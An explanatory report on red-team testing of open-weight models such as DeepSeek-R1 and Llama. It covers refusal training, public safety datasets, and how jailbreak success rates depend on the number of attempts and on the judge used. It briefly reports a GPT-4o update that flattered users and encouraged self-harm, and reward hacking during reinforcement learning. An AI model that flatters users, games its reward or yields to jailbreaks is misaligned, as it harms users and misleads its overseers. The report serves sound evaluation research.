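# Red-team results on open-weight models and the limits of public refusal data

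## Background: open weights, refusals and red-team tests

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best-known ones are large language models, programs that produce text in response to written requests. Their developers usually train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Government institutes and university groups test this training by sending a model requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and counting how often it answers. Much of this testing concerns DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and Meta's Llama family. The counts can change a great deal with the wording of the requests. One suspected cause is the training data, because a model that learned to refuse from crude examples may recognize only crude requests.

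### What "open-weight" means

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers, and the finished set is stored as a very large file. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, contrasts two ways of releasing a model. People can use a closed model only through its developer's chatbot or programming interface, where the developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who uses it and for what. The weights of an open-weight model are published, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model, adapt it and pass it on.

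The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of openness, from models nobody outside the company can use, through hosted chatbots and API access, to releases that include weights, training code and training data. Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 have public weights but no public training data, which is one reason the common label "open source" fits them badly. A researcher can download every parameter of DeepSeek-R1 and still have no list of the requests that DeepSeek trained it to refuse.

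*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, lists several good reasons to want open weights: users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own task and rely on a version that no provider can change. The study also found that the leading open models of mid-2026 performed about as well on AISI's cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An open model that answers harmful requests can therefore give more competent help than one could a year or two ago.

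### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge, some of it dangerous, from an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers shape what the model does with that knowledge. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers train refusals with example answers, preference comparisons or reinforcement learning, and often combine these methods.

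Example answers are the simplest. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the weights so that the model gives the refusal a higher probability. Training on nothing but refusals tends to produce a model that turns down everything, so developers usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as a weighted sum:

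total loss = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

Here "loss" measures how far the model is from giving the listed answer, which is a refusal in the harmful set and real help in the harmless set. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses.

In preference training, people compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and training moves the model toward the preferred kind. Nobody has to write an ideal answer in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a second model trained to predict human preferences, or from a fixed rule that checks whether the answer is harmful.

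All of these methods need harmful requests to train on. A developer can write them in-house or download a public refusal dataset, which is a freely available collection of harmful requests with refusals, preference labels or harm labels attached. Either way the number of requests is finite, so the model has to generalize to requests that weren't in its training data.

Xue and colleagues studied what a model learns from such examples. Harmful requests contain plenty of innocent language. For example, a request for help with a deceptive advertising video mentions making a video and asks for help. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only the innocent content, then gave the rewrites to a small Llama 3 variant whose refusals had already been removed. Before new refusal training, the model declined about 4% of them. After training on refusals alone, it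 declined all of them, and when harmless examples carried 80% of the training weight (α = 0.2), it still declined 71%. When the researchers paraphrased the rewrites until they were only loosely related to the originals, the 71% rate fell to 45%.

Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. The experiment tested only innocent requests, so it cannot show that the model answers harmful requests when their wording is unfamiliar. But the model's refusals clearly spread to requests that resembled its training examples, and a model that refuses on this basis can also fail to refuse harmful requests that don't resemble them.

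### Blunt and expert-worded requests

A new waiter has read every cookbook in the restaurant but has never served a customer. The manager teaches the waiter not to serve nuts to anyone with a nut allergy, using practice orders such as walnut bread and hazelnut ice cream. An allergic guest then orders a frangipane tart. If asked, the waiter would say that frangipane contains ground almonds, but the waiter serves the tart because every practice order had "nut" in its name. Later the waiter refuses the same guest a doughnut because "doughnut" contains "nut".

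The walnut bread corresponds to a blunt request, which states a harmful aim in everyday words. The tart corresponds to an expert-worded request, which asks for hazardous help in specialist terms or presents it as a specialist's task. The doughnut corresponds to over-refusal. The waiter knew enough to get the tart right, but had learned to apply the rule to a word.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called the general version of this failure "mismatched generalization", in which safety training fails to extend to an area where the model has capabilities. They attributed it to pretraining on a larger and more varied body of text than safety training uses, which leaves a model able to do things it never practiced refusing. They argued that scaling models up would not fix this and might make it worse unless safety training broadened too. Their evidence came from deliberate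 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both long superseded, and it does not establish that specialist vocabulary is one of the gaps. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots behave harmfully more often in languages that are scarce in their training data, which suggests a similar gap.

For a long time, standard safety tests measured little about how models handle specialist vocabulary. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SoSBench*, point out that existing tests mostly used requests that take minimal knowledge to understand, or low-risk formats such as multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. A model could do well on the simple requests by reacting to alarming everyday words. *SoSBench* contains 3,000 requests across six scientific fields, each built around a concept that regulators classify as hazardous and that takes specialist knowledge to interpret.

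The restaurant analogy leaves out people with legitimate reasons to ask. Nobody with a nut allergy has a good reason to order the tart, but toxicologists and security engineers ask expert-worded questions every day for work. Bengio and colleagues give the example of weaknesses in national plans for biological threats, which matter to both defenders and attackers. A developer who trained a model to refuse everything that sounds technical would close the gap but lose many legitimate users. Models may therefore be right to answer some expert-worded questions, so testers have to choose requests where answering is harder to justify.

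### What red teams measure

The people who search for such failures are called red teams. According to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the name became popular in the United States through Cold War military simulations in which red stood for the enemy. People in computer security adopted it for professionals who attack a network to expose its weaknesses, and AI researchers borrowed it from them. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

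Red-teaming a language model mostly means writing prompts. CSET notes that some experts consider this closer to stress testing than to a simulated break-in, and that organizations use the term so differently that a "red-teamed" model is not necessarily a safe one. The NIST definition also mentions collaboration with developers, but testers can work without it when a model's weights are open. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body within NIST, downloaded the Chinese company's model and ran it on its own servers.

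CAISI tested the coverage and robustness of GLM-5.2's refusals. Coverage is how much of the range of harmful requests a model refuses when asked directly. Robustness is how well those refusals hold when someone adds a jailbreak, which is text meant to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. For the cyber part of the test, CAISI used 30 requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. It gave them to each model unaltered, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model.

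A model can do well on coverage and badly on robustness, or the reverse. Suppose testers send 100 harmful requests to two models. Model A refuses 95 of them, but only 30 once the testers add a jailbreak, so its coverage is wide and its robustness poor. Model B refuses 50 without a jailbreak and 48 with one, so its refusals are robust but cover only half the requests. CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 are closer to Model B's. The model answered sensitive questions more often than the US models in the comparison, but public jailbreaks often reduced the amount of relevant detail in its answers.

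Expert-worded requests test the coverage of refusal training, because the tester adds nothing to the question to get around a refusal. Developers improve robustness through adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them. Bengio and colleagues report that nearly all state-of-the-art models now undergo it. However, adversarial training requires specific examples of each failure, so a developer who trains only against jailbreaks may leave a gap in biology unchanged.

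### Why open weights raise the stakes

A company that hosts a model can add system-level safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers or monitoring for suspicious use. If the model answers a dangerous question it should have refused, a filter may still catch the answer. Someone who runs only the weights can leave these safeguards out, so that only the model's own refusals remain. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think developers should still publish filters alongside their weights, but note that users can trivially disable them.

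System-level safeguards complicate comparisons between open and closed models. CAISI tested the closed US models with these safeguards on, as the public uses them, and tested GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese open-weight models with none added, as a self-hosting user would run them. This is a sensible way to compare what users can get, but it is weaker evidence of whose refusal training is better, since a filter may account for some of the US models' refusals.

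Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once they release it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI reverted an April 2025 update to the closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If a red team finds a gap in an open model's refusals after release, the developer can publish a better version, but people can still use the old copies.

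According to AISI, anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, often easily. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The original refusals still matter. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove them, and testing an unmodified model is the only way to measure what its developer's refusal training achieved.

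Few developers test for these conditions. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evaluation practices for 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family was evaluated with all four approaches the paper proposes for open weights, and most were evaluated with none.

### From training data to a published rate

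A headline figure for a model's failures is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that received an answer judged harmful. The developer first trains the model on a collection of refusals. Testers then write harmful requests, and a judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether each response is harmful. The testers publish the resulting rate. The term "attack success rate" is standard even when testers only ask the model directly.

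A high rate of harmful answers in a red-team test can have several causes. The training examples may have been too few or too crude. The testers may also have picked unusually hard requests, or ones that a reasonable expert would answer, and the rate depends on how strictly they define harm. Blaming the training data requires ruling out the other causes, and the developers of the most-tested models have largely not disclosed what that data was. A poor score for DeepSeek-R1 is therefore evidence about public refusal datasets only if there is some reason to think that the model learned from them, or from similar material, and that refusals learned from crude requests fail to carry over to expert ones.

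## What safety data the tested models were trained on

Meta and DeepSeek keep their refusal training data private. A few other developers publish theirs, which relies on a small group of public refusal datasets that draw heavily on one another.

### The early public datasets

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released two of the first public safety datasets. HH-RLHF, named for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback", contains pairs of answers with the one a person preferred marked. The other dataset contains conversations in which people deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. DeepSeek later used these red-team conversations as a safety test. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists their main subjects as discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and nonviolent wrongdoing such as deception. The list puts terrorism under violence and has no separate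 headings for chemistry, biology or hacking.

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, both from Peking University, and Aegis, from the chipmaker Nvidia, add labels for specific kinds of harm. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a safety classifier on all three, then tested whether it could identify harmful answers in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF and harmful requests in Aegis. Labels on answers are harder to turn into refusal training than labels on requests, because the developer has to train a reward model on the labeled answers or keep only the safe ones.

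The datasets also define harm differently. Li and colleagues drew on these three and three other sources, and compiled 19 category lists containing 167 policies, some of which came from company human-resources rules and from education. A category such as "illegal activity" in one dataset may have no exact counterpart in another, so nobody can add up the labels to work out how much public data concerns chemistry or cyber.

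Most of the early material is plainly worded. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, counted the jailbreak tactics in samples of 500 requests from several public datasets. Requests averaged 1.8 tactics in HH-RLHF and 2.1 in the Peking University data, compared with 6.3 in jailbreaks that ordinary users had written in real chats. The researchers worried that models trained on the public data would lack robustness, and they built a new dataset to supply the missing jailbreaks.

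### WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot

Ai2 and its partners made the three datasets that matter most for the fully open models. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildGuardMix, a dataset for training a moderation classifier, which is a small model that labels requests and answers as harmful or not. The dataset has 92,000 labeled examples, 86,759 of them for training. The harmful requests that the team generated cover 13 subcategories under four headings: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

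The training part contains roughly 35,400 harmful requests and 30,000 harmless ones, based on the counts Rao and colleagues give for each source. The harmful requests break down as follows.

| Origin of the harmful requests | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated, plainly worded | 16,513 | 47% |
| Machine-generated, with a jailbreak | 15,778 | 45% |
| Written by annotators for earlier datasets | 2,130 | 6% |
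| Taken from real chats with AI models | 944 | 3% |

To make the jailbreak versions, the researchers had a language model rewrite plain requests using two to seven tactics from real chat logs. The rewriting can make refusals more robust but does little for coverage, because different versions of a request about credit-card fraud don't teach the model about other topics.

The annotator-written requests in WildGuardMix come from HH-RLHF and Anthropic's red-team data, including the portions that make up the Aegis training set. A developer who combines WildGuardMix with Aegis therefore gets some of the same requests twice. These datasets are still in use. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) pairs real conversations from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix with newly written safety rules.

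WildJailbreak, the dataset from *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, is larger, with 262,000 pairs of requests and answers, all of them synthetic. It contains four kinds of request:

- harmful requests in plain words
- harmful requests with a jailbreak
- harmless requests that look like harmful ones
- harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak

WildJailbreak includes harmless requests to limit over-refusal. Its plain harmful requests are designed to state their unsafe aims explicitly. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), a study that trained a model to reason about whether to refuse, reproduces two of the harmful entries. One concerns blackmail in business negotiations, and the other concerns the theft and sale of intellectual property. Two examples can't represent the whole dataset, but both fit its makers' description, and a reader needs no technical training to see that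 they are harmful.

Harmful training requests also tend to share a grammatical form. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of refusal training in many languages, reports that its safety data would have paired short task requests, one-sentence commands that open with a word like "Write" or "Explain", almost only with refusals. The study therefore used a language model to turn short WildGuardMix requests into harmless ones of the same form, and added those to the training data. Without such a correction, a model could learn to refuse requests because of their form, much as Xue and colleagues' models learned to refuse innocent content that had appeared in harmful requests.

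CoCoNot has a different purpose, which is to teach models when not to comply, and harm is only one of the reasons. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used 10,983 of its requests and listed its categories. Besides unsafe requests, these include incomplete requests, requests the model has no means to fulfill, questions without a determinate answer, and questions that treat the model as a human being, such as asking it to describe its childhood. Training on these other categories is useful, but it doesn't teach a model about dangerous subjects such as nerve agents.

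### Chemistry, biology and cyber

None of these category lists shows how much of a dataset concerns CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. In WildGuardMix, both would most naturally fall under malicious uses, a category that also covers many other topics. The labels also don't record how a request is worded. A crude question about poisoning a neighbor and a toxicologist's question about the same poison could have the same label, although only the first resembles the plain requests common in these datasets.

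WildGuardMix combines machine-generated plain requests, machine-generated jailbreaks, public chat logs and older annotator-written datasets. In the process Rao and colleagues describe, no chemists, biologists or security engineers write requests about their own field. A language model given a list of social harms could produce expert-worded requests, but it would be unlikely to unless someone asked for them.

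The filters probably make this worse. The WildGuardMix team used OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic classifier, to find harmful requests in real chats. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* used the same tool and notes that it sometimes misses nuanced unsafe requests. The WildGuardMix team also had GPT-4 check machine-generated examples that came with answers, and recategorized those whose labels did not match. A technical request that the tool checking it classified as harmless would not have entered the dataset as an example to refuse. Neither paper measures this effect, but selecting requests that a general-purpose classifier flags as harmful should be expected to favor blunt ones.

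The two Ai2 teams justify their designs by citing jailbreaks, over-refusal and accurate labeling, not the risk of publishing hazardous expert knowledge. The scarcity of specialist material therefore looks more like a by-product of the method than a policy, although a deliberate omission would be easy to defend. WildGuardMix pairs many harmful requests with compliant answers as well as refusals, since a classifier needs to see both, and an expert-level chemistry section built the same way would have put dangerous technical answers on the internet. A dataset containing only requests and refusals would carry less of this risk.

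### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 publish their safety data

In November 2024, Ai2 released Tülu 3, a family of models it made by doing all the post-training itself on Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models. Ai2 published the training requests, the answers and the code, which was unusual. Lambert and colleagues noted that no developer had released the post-training data for any of the 50 top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous models' answers.

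Olmo 3 followed in late 2025. Ai2 pretrained this model too and released the pretraining data. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the requests used in the first post-training stage of the "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The listed safety requests for both families come from the same three datasets.

| Requests | Tülu 3, example answers | Tülu 3, preferences | Olmo 3 Think 7B, example answers | Olmo 3 Think 32B, example answers |
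|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 10,983 | 10,227 | 9,549 |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 26,356 | 38,315 | 36,673 |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 26,356 | 41,100 | 40,002 |
| All three | 110,983 | 63,695 | 89,642 | 86,224 |
| Whole training mix | 939,344 | 425,145 | 2,268,468 | 2,253,916 |
| Safety share | 11.8% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 3.8% |

Safety requests make up a smaller share of Olmo 3's data mostly because it includes much more mathematics and code, since the number of safety requests fell by only about a fifth. The totals for both families overstate the number of harmful requests because all three datasets include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The preference column for Tülu 3 covers a pool of data, and no model size used all of it.

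Lambert and colleagues judged the original WildGuardMix answers too weak and had GPT-4o write new ones. Tülu 3 therefore learned to imitate how a closed OpenAI model responds to public requests. The new answers are also public, so anyone can check them, but if GPT-4o helped where it should have refused, Tülu 3 may have learned to do the same.

Lambert and colleagues also removed training requests that overlapped with their own safety tests, about 1% of each of the two larger datasets. Tülu 3's scores on those tests therefore can't come from memorizing the questions word for word. The model's safety scores dropped when the researchers left out the safety data. The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, used only mathematics and instruction-following tasks with checkable answers, so it added no refusals.

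Tülu 3 is built on Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not published. Pretraining text from the web can contain refusals written by other chatbots. Olmo 3's pretraining data is public, which makes it the better case for studying public data. The version of Olmo 3 that answers without written reasoning also learned from public refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* found rows derived from WildGuardMix in that version's training data and removed them before running its own experiments.

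### Llama

Meta has described how it made safety data for the Llama models, but has not released the data. Outsiders can learn the general method, but not whether the training included a single expert-worded question about a pathogen. When Ai2 introduced WildJailbreak in 2024, *WILDTEAMING at Scale* described the safety training data of all frontier models as closed, even for models with open weights.

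Meta may well have used public requests too. Some of the researchers on the 2026 study that reused BeaverTails and WildGuardMix worked at Meta, so people at the company know these datasets. This does not show that a released Llama model learned its refusals from them.

Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 are useful to compare because they were post-trained from the same pretrained weights. If one refuses an expert-worded request and the other answers it, the cause lies in post-training, which includes the safety data but also the training methods and all the other post-training data.

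### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published more about its safety training than Meta did about the role of any single dataset, but it released only numbers, not the training requests. The training had two main parts.

DeepSeek first built a safety reward model to score answers during reinforcement learning. It collected 106,000 requests with model-generated answers, and annotators or tools marked each answer "safe" or "unsafe" according to the company's guidelines. DeepSeek trained the reward model to score one answer at a time. For harmlessness, the reward model scored DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning as well as the final answer.

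*DeepSeek-R1* does not state where the 106,000 requests came from. It does give a source for the equivalent data on helpfulness, which consists of 66,000 pairs of answers to questions from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them. DeepSeek does not say whether the safety requests came from the same places. The company used Anthropic's red-team data as a test, but this does not suggest that it trained on that data, since a careful developer would avoid training on its own test questions.

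In the second part, DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning, drawing on a set of general helpfulness questions that included 12,000 about harmlessness. The final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included general and safety questions. In the first round, each step used 32 different questions. If the final round did the same, its last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, including mathematics and code, so R1 trained on only a fraction of the available safety questions. DeepSeek kept this phase short because longer training against a preference-based reward can teach a model to earn high scores without giving better answers.

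R1 may have picked up refusals elsewhere. Before the final round of training, DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 example answers, of which 178,000 covered general tasks such as writing and translation. Some of these came from the data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The published breakdown has no safety category, but the general examples could include refusals. DeepSeek also found that it had unintentionally included many web pages with answers from OpenAI's models in its pretraining text. These pages could have taught R1's base model what a refusal looks like.

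DeepSeek's in-house safety test shows which harms the company checked for, but it is only indirect evidence of what the company trained R1 to refuse. The test has 28 subcategories, on subjects including cybercrime, terrorism and drug manufacture. Each subcategory has 20 questions in Chinese and their English translations, making 1,120 questions in all.

### Distilled and fine-tuned models

Many of the models people run are derived from other models. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it made by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 example answers. It had assembled those answers before the round of reinforcement learning that used the safety reward model to train R1 to be harmless. The distilled models therefore never went through that round, and anything they learned about refusing had to come from the example answers or from the original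 Qwen or Llama model.

The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models started from different kinds of models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B started from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, which had not gone through Meta's refusal training. The four Qwen derivatives also started from base models. Comparing the two Llama derivatives therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size, because only the larger one started with refusal training that distillation could weaken.

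If a model built by another company has "Llama" in its name, Meta pretrained the model it was built on, but its refusals may not come from Meta's training. Among the models in Lambert and colleagues' comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron started from Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1, while Nous Research's Hermes 3 started from the pretrained version. People who fine-tune a model for medicine or programming may add no safety data, because they are not trying to improve refusals. But the multilingual study fine-tuned both Llama and Olmo models on a mix that included safety data, so a derivative's refusals can also be newer than the original model's.

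### Which models learned mainly from public refusal data

| Model | Documented safety data | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Requests from CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, with published answers | Public |
| Olmo 3 | The same three datasets in the Think version, and WildGuardMix in the version without written reasoning | Public |
| Llama, as post-trained by Meta | A description of the method, without the data | Undisclosed |
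| DeepSeek-R1 | 106,000 labeled requests and 12,000 harmlessness questions, from unstated sources | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Meta's undisclosed refusal training, then 800,000 examples with no listed safety category | Derivative |
| The other five R1 distillations | The same 800,000 examples, on top of base models | Derivative |

Of these models, only Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 can be described as trained mainly with public refusal data. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 may each have used some. For most of the distilled models, it is unclear whether they had any deliberate refusal training. Using DeepSeek-R1's failures to judge public datasets requires assuming that DeepSeek's private data resembles those datasets, which outsiders can't check. Tests of Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 don't require that assumption.

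## How an answer becomes an attack success rate

To calculate an attack success rate, testers choose harmful requests, sometimes add a jailbreak, collect the model's answers, have a judge mark each one, and average the marks. A different choice at any step can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

### The formula and the requests

For a test with n requests,

attack success rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n

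where Jᵢ is 1 if the judge finds the answer to request number i harmful, and 0 otherwise. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because n counts requests and not attacks. Someone who tries 30 jailbreaks on each of 50 requests makes 1,500 attempts, but n is still 50. The tester needs a rule for turning 30 attempts into a single 0 or 1, and the most lenient rule, which counts any success, gives the highest rate.

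The formula also gives every request the same weight. HarmBench, a widely used public test, includes requests for copyrighted song lyrics, and a failure on one of these adds as much to the rate as a failure on a request about a weapon. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model did poorly on HarmBench's intellectual property questions. Some requests in other tests are hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests from an earlier study that were meant to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two would not, and the other seven were borderline.

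The attack success rate also depends on the settings used to collect answers. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable word, so the same request gets nearly the same answer each time. Testers must also decide how to count requests that a filter blocks before the model can answer. DeepSeek counted them as safe responses, and R1's safety score on HarmBench was more than 50 points higher with the filter than without it.

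### Sampling error with 50 requests

In January 2025, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench's 400 and reported a 100% attack success rate. A different 50 might have given a different result, so the figure needs an error bar.

The usual 95% interval for a rate p measured on n requests is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain why this interval fails on small tests. When a model answers 50 of 50 requests, p is 1, the square root is 0, and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to answer all other requests too. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that avoids this problem. The Wilson intervals for several results follow.

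| Result | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| 18 of 50 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| 13 of 50 | 26% | 16% to 40% |
| 8 of 8 | 100% | 68% to 100% |

Fifty requests are enough to separate a model that answers all of them from one that answers 13, but too few to rank a model that answers 13 against one that answers 18. Results for a single category of harm are even less certain. Cisco's 50 requests covered six categories, or about eight per category, and answering eight out of eight is consistent with a true rate as low as 68%.

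These intervals assume that the requests are independent. The questions in DeepSeek's in-house test are not, because each appears in both Chinese and English, and a model that answers one version is likely to answer the other. Bowyer and colleagues show that ignoring such related questions makes error bars too narrow. An interval also applies only to the kind of request in the test. Cisco's result supports an estimate for the rest of HarmBench, but testing more HarmBench requests would not give an error bar for expert-worded questions about pathogens.

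### The effect of trying many jailbreaks

If a jailbreak works with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries works is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and an attack counts as successful when any of 30 independent attempts works, the expected attack success rate is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A model that resists 95% of individual attempts can therefore appear to fail on most requests.

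The 79% figure holds only if every request is equally vulnerable. Suppose half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed on 10% of tries. The average is still 5%, but after 30 tries only about 48% of the requests will have produced a harmful answer. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. They also found that which of two attacks does better can depend on the number of tries. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes simple alterations to the text did worse than a more elaborate one on the first try, but had overtaken it by the 15th.

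The number of tries can matter more than the quality of the jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison on a Llama 2 model in which a new method scored 89% with 392 answers per request to choose from, while an established method scored 31% with one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives at least one success 98% of the time. They also sent 160 requests with no jailbreak to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model scored 88%, though with a different judge. Both models date from 2023, but the arithmetic applies to any model that answers partly at random.

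Testers who try many jailbreaks can report either the highest success rate that any single jailbreak achieved across all requests (best per model) or the share of requests on which at least one jailbreak worked (best per prompt). The table shows how much the two rates differ for 30 requests and 30 jailbreaks, if every jailbreak works independently on 5% of tries.

| Rule | Expected rate | Similar rule in use |
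|---|---|---|
| One jailbreak per request, paired at random | 5% | *DeepSeek-R1*, with 2,232 jailbreak templates |
| Best jailbreak per model | about 14% | CAISI, with 30 public jailbreaks |
| Best jailbreak per prompt | 79% | Cisco, with an automated search |

The middle figure exceeds 5% only through luck. Among 30 equally weak jailbreaks, one will happen to do well on these particular requests, and the testers will pick it. They can avoid this by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and measuring its success rate on another. CAISI does this when it tests whether hidden instructions can hijack a model working as an agent, but it describes no such split for its jailbreak test.

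Using the best attack for each prompt suits a question about determined attackers, who can keep trying until something works. Using the single best attack for each model better reflects someone who copies a well-known jailbreak from the internet. Cisco's 100% and a CAISI rate measure different things, so the difference between them is not evidence about the models.

### How judges decide

The judge that needs the least compute is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". Any answer without one of them counts as a success for the attacker, even if it is nonsense, and an answer that apologizes and then helps counts as a refusal. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a test of 2,400 hazardous scientific questions, reduces the second problem by having a language model check whether answers with a refusal phrase still contain substantive help. The combination matched human labels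 on 498 of 500 answers.

Other tests use a trained classifier, such as the one built on Llama 2 13B that comes with HarmBench. When DeepSeek ran HarmBench, it found this classifier unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o, a general model that follows written instructions for judging. DeepSeek also used GPT-4o to judge its in-house test, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports more than 95% agreement between GPT-4o and people on a sample of answers from that test.

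*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much lower accuracy for trained judges. The study collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, mostly produced under attack. It then tested HarmBench's classifier and three other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to requests with no jailbreak, so strange text produced by attacks can't fully explain the judges' errors.

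The two results conflict less than they seem to. People labeled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the study left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. DeepSeek's sample presumably included many plain refusals. The study also did not test GPT-4o. The four judges it did test were poor at separating real help from answers that only look like help, which is the distinction that matters most for expert-worded requests.

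Judge errors change the average rate in a predictable way. If a is the true share of harmful answers, then

expected rate = (share of harmful answers caught × a) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − a))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe models, each producing harmful answers half the time. The judge is right on 80% of each model's answers, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The 60% rate results if the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. A judge's overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a comparison is fair, and testers should report both kinds of error separately for each model.

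Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 such answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. With a precision of 50%, a reported rate of 80% becomes 40%. In one of the study's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after this correction. The correction doesn't account for harmful answers the judge missed. *ADVERSA* (2026) raises the possibility that judges miss successful jailbreaks because they are themselves models with refusal training, which may make them score too conservatively.

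Testers can also write a rubric for each question, listing what a harmful answer would contain. CAISI uses rubrics to count the relevant keywords in an answer, and FORTRESS, a test with prompts written by specialists, also has them. A rubric takes more work, but it gives the judge some of the subject knowledge it may lack. *SciHazard* automates this work. A language model searches the web and specialist databases, then writes a ten-item checklist of what a working answer would need and marks the items without which the whole procedure would fail.

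### SciHazard's score and its validation

*SciHazard* replaces the yes-or-no mark with a score for each answer:

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

- S is the harm score.
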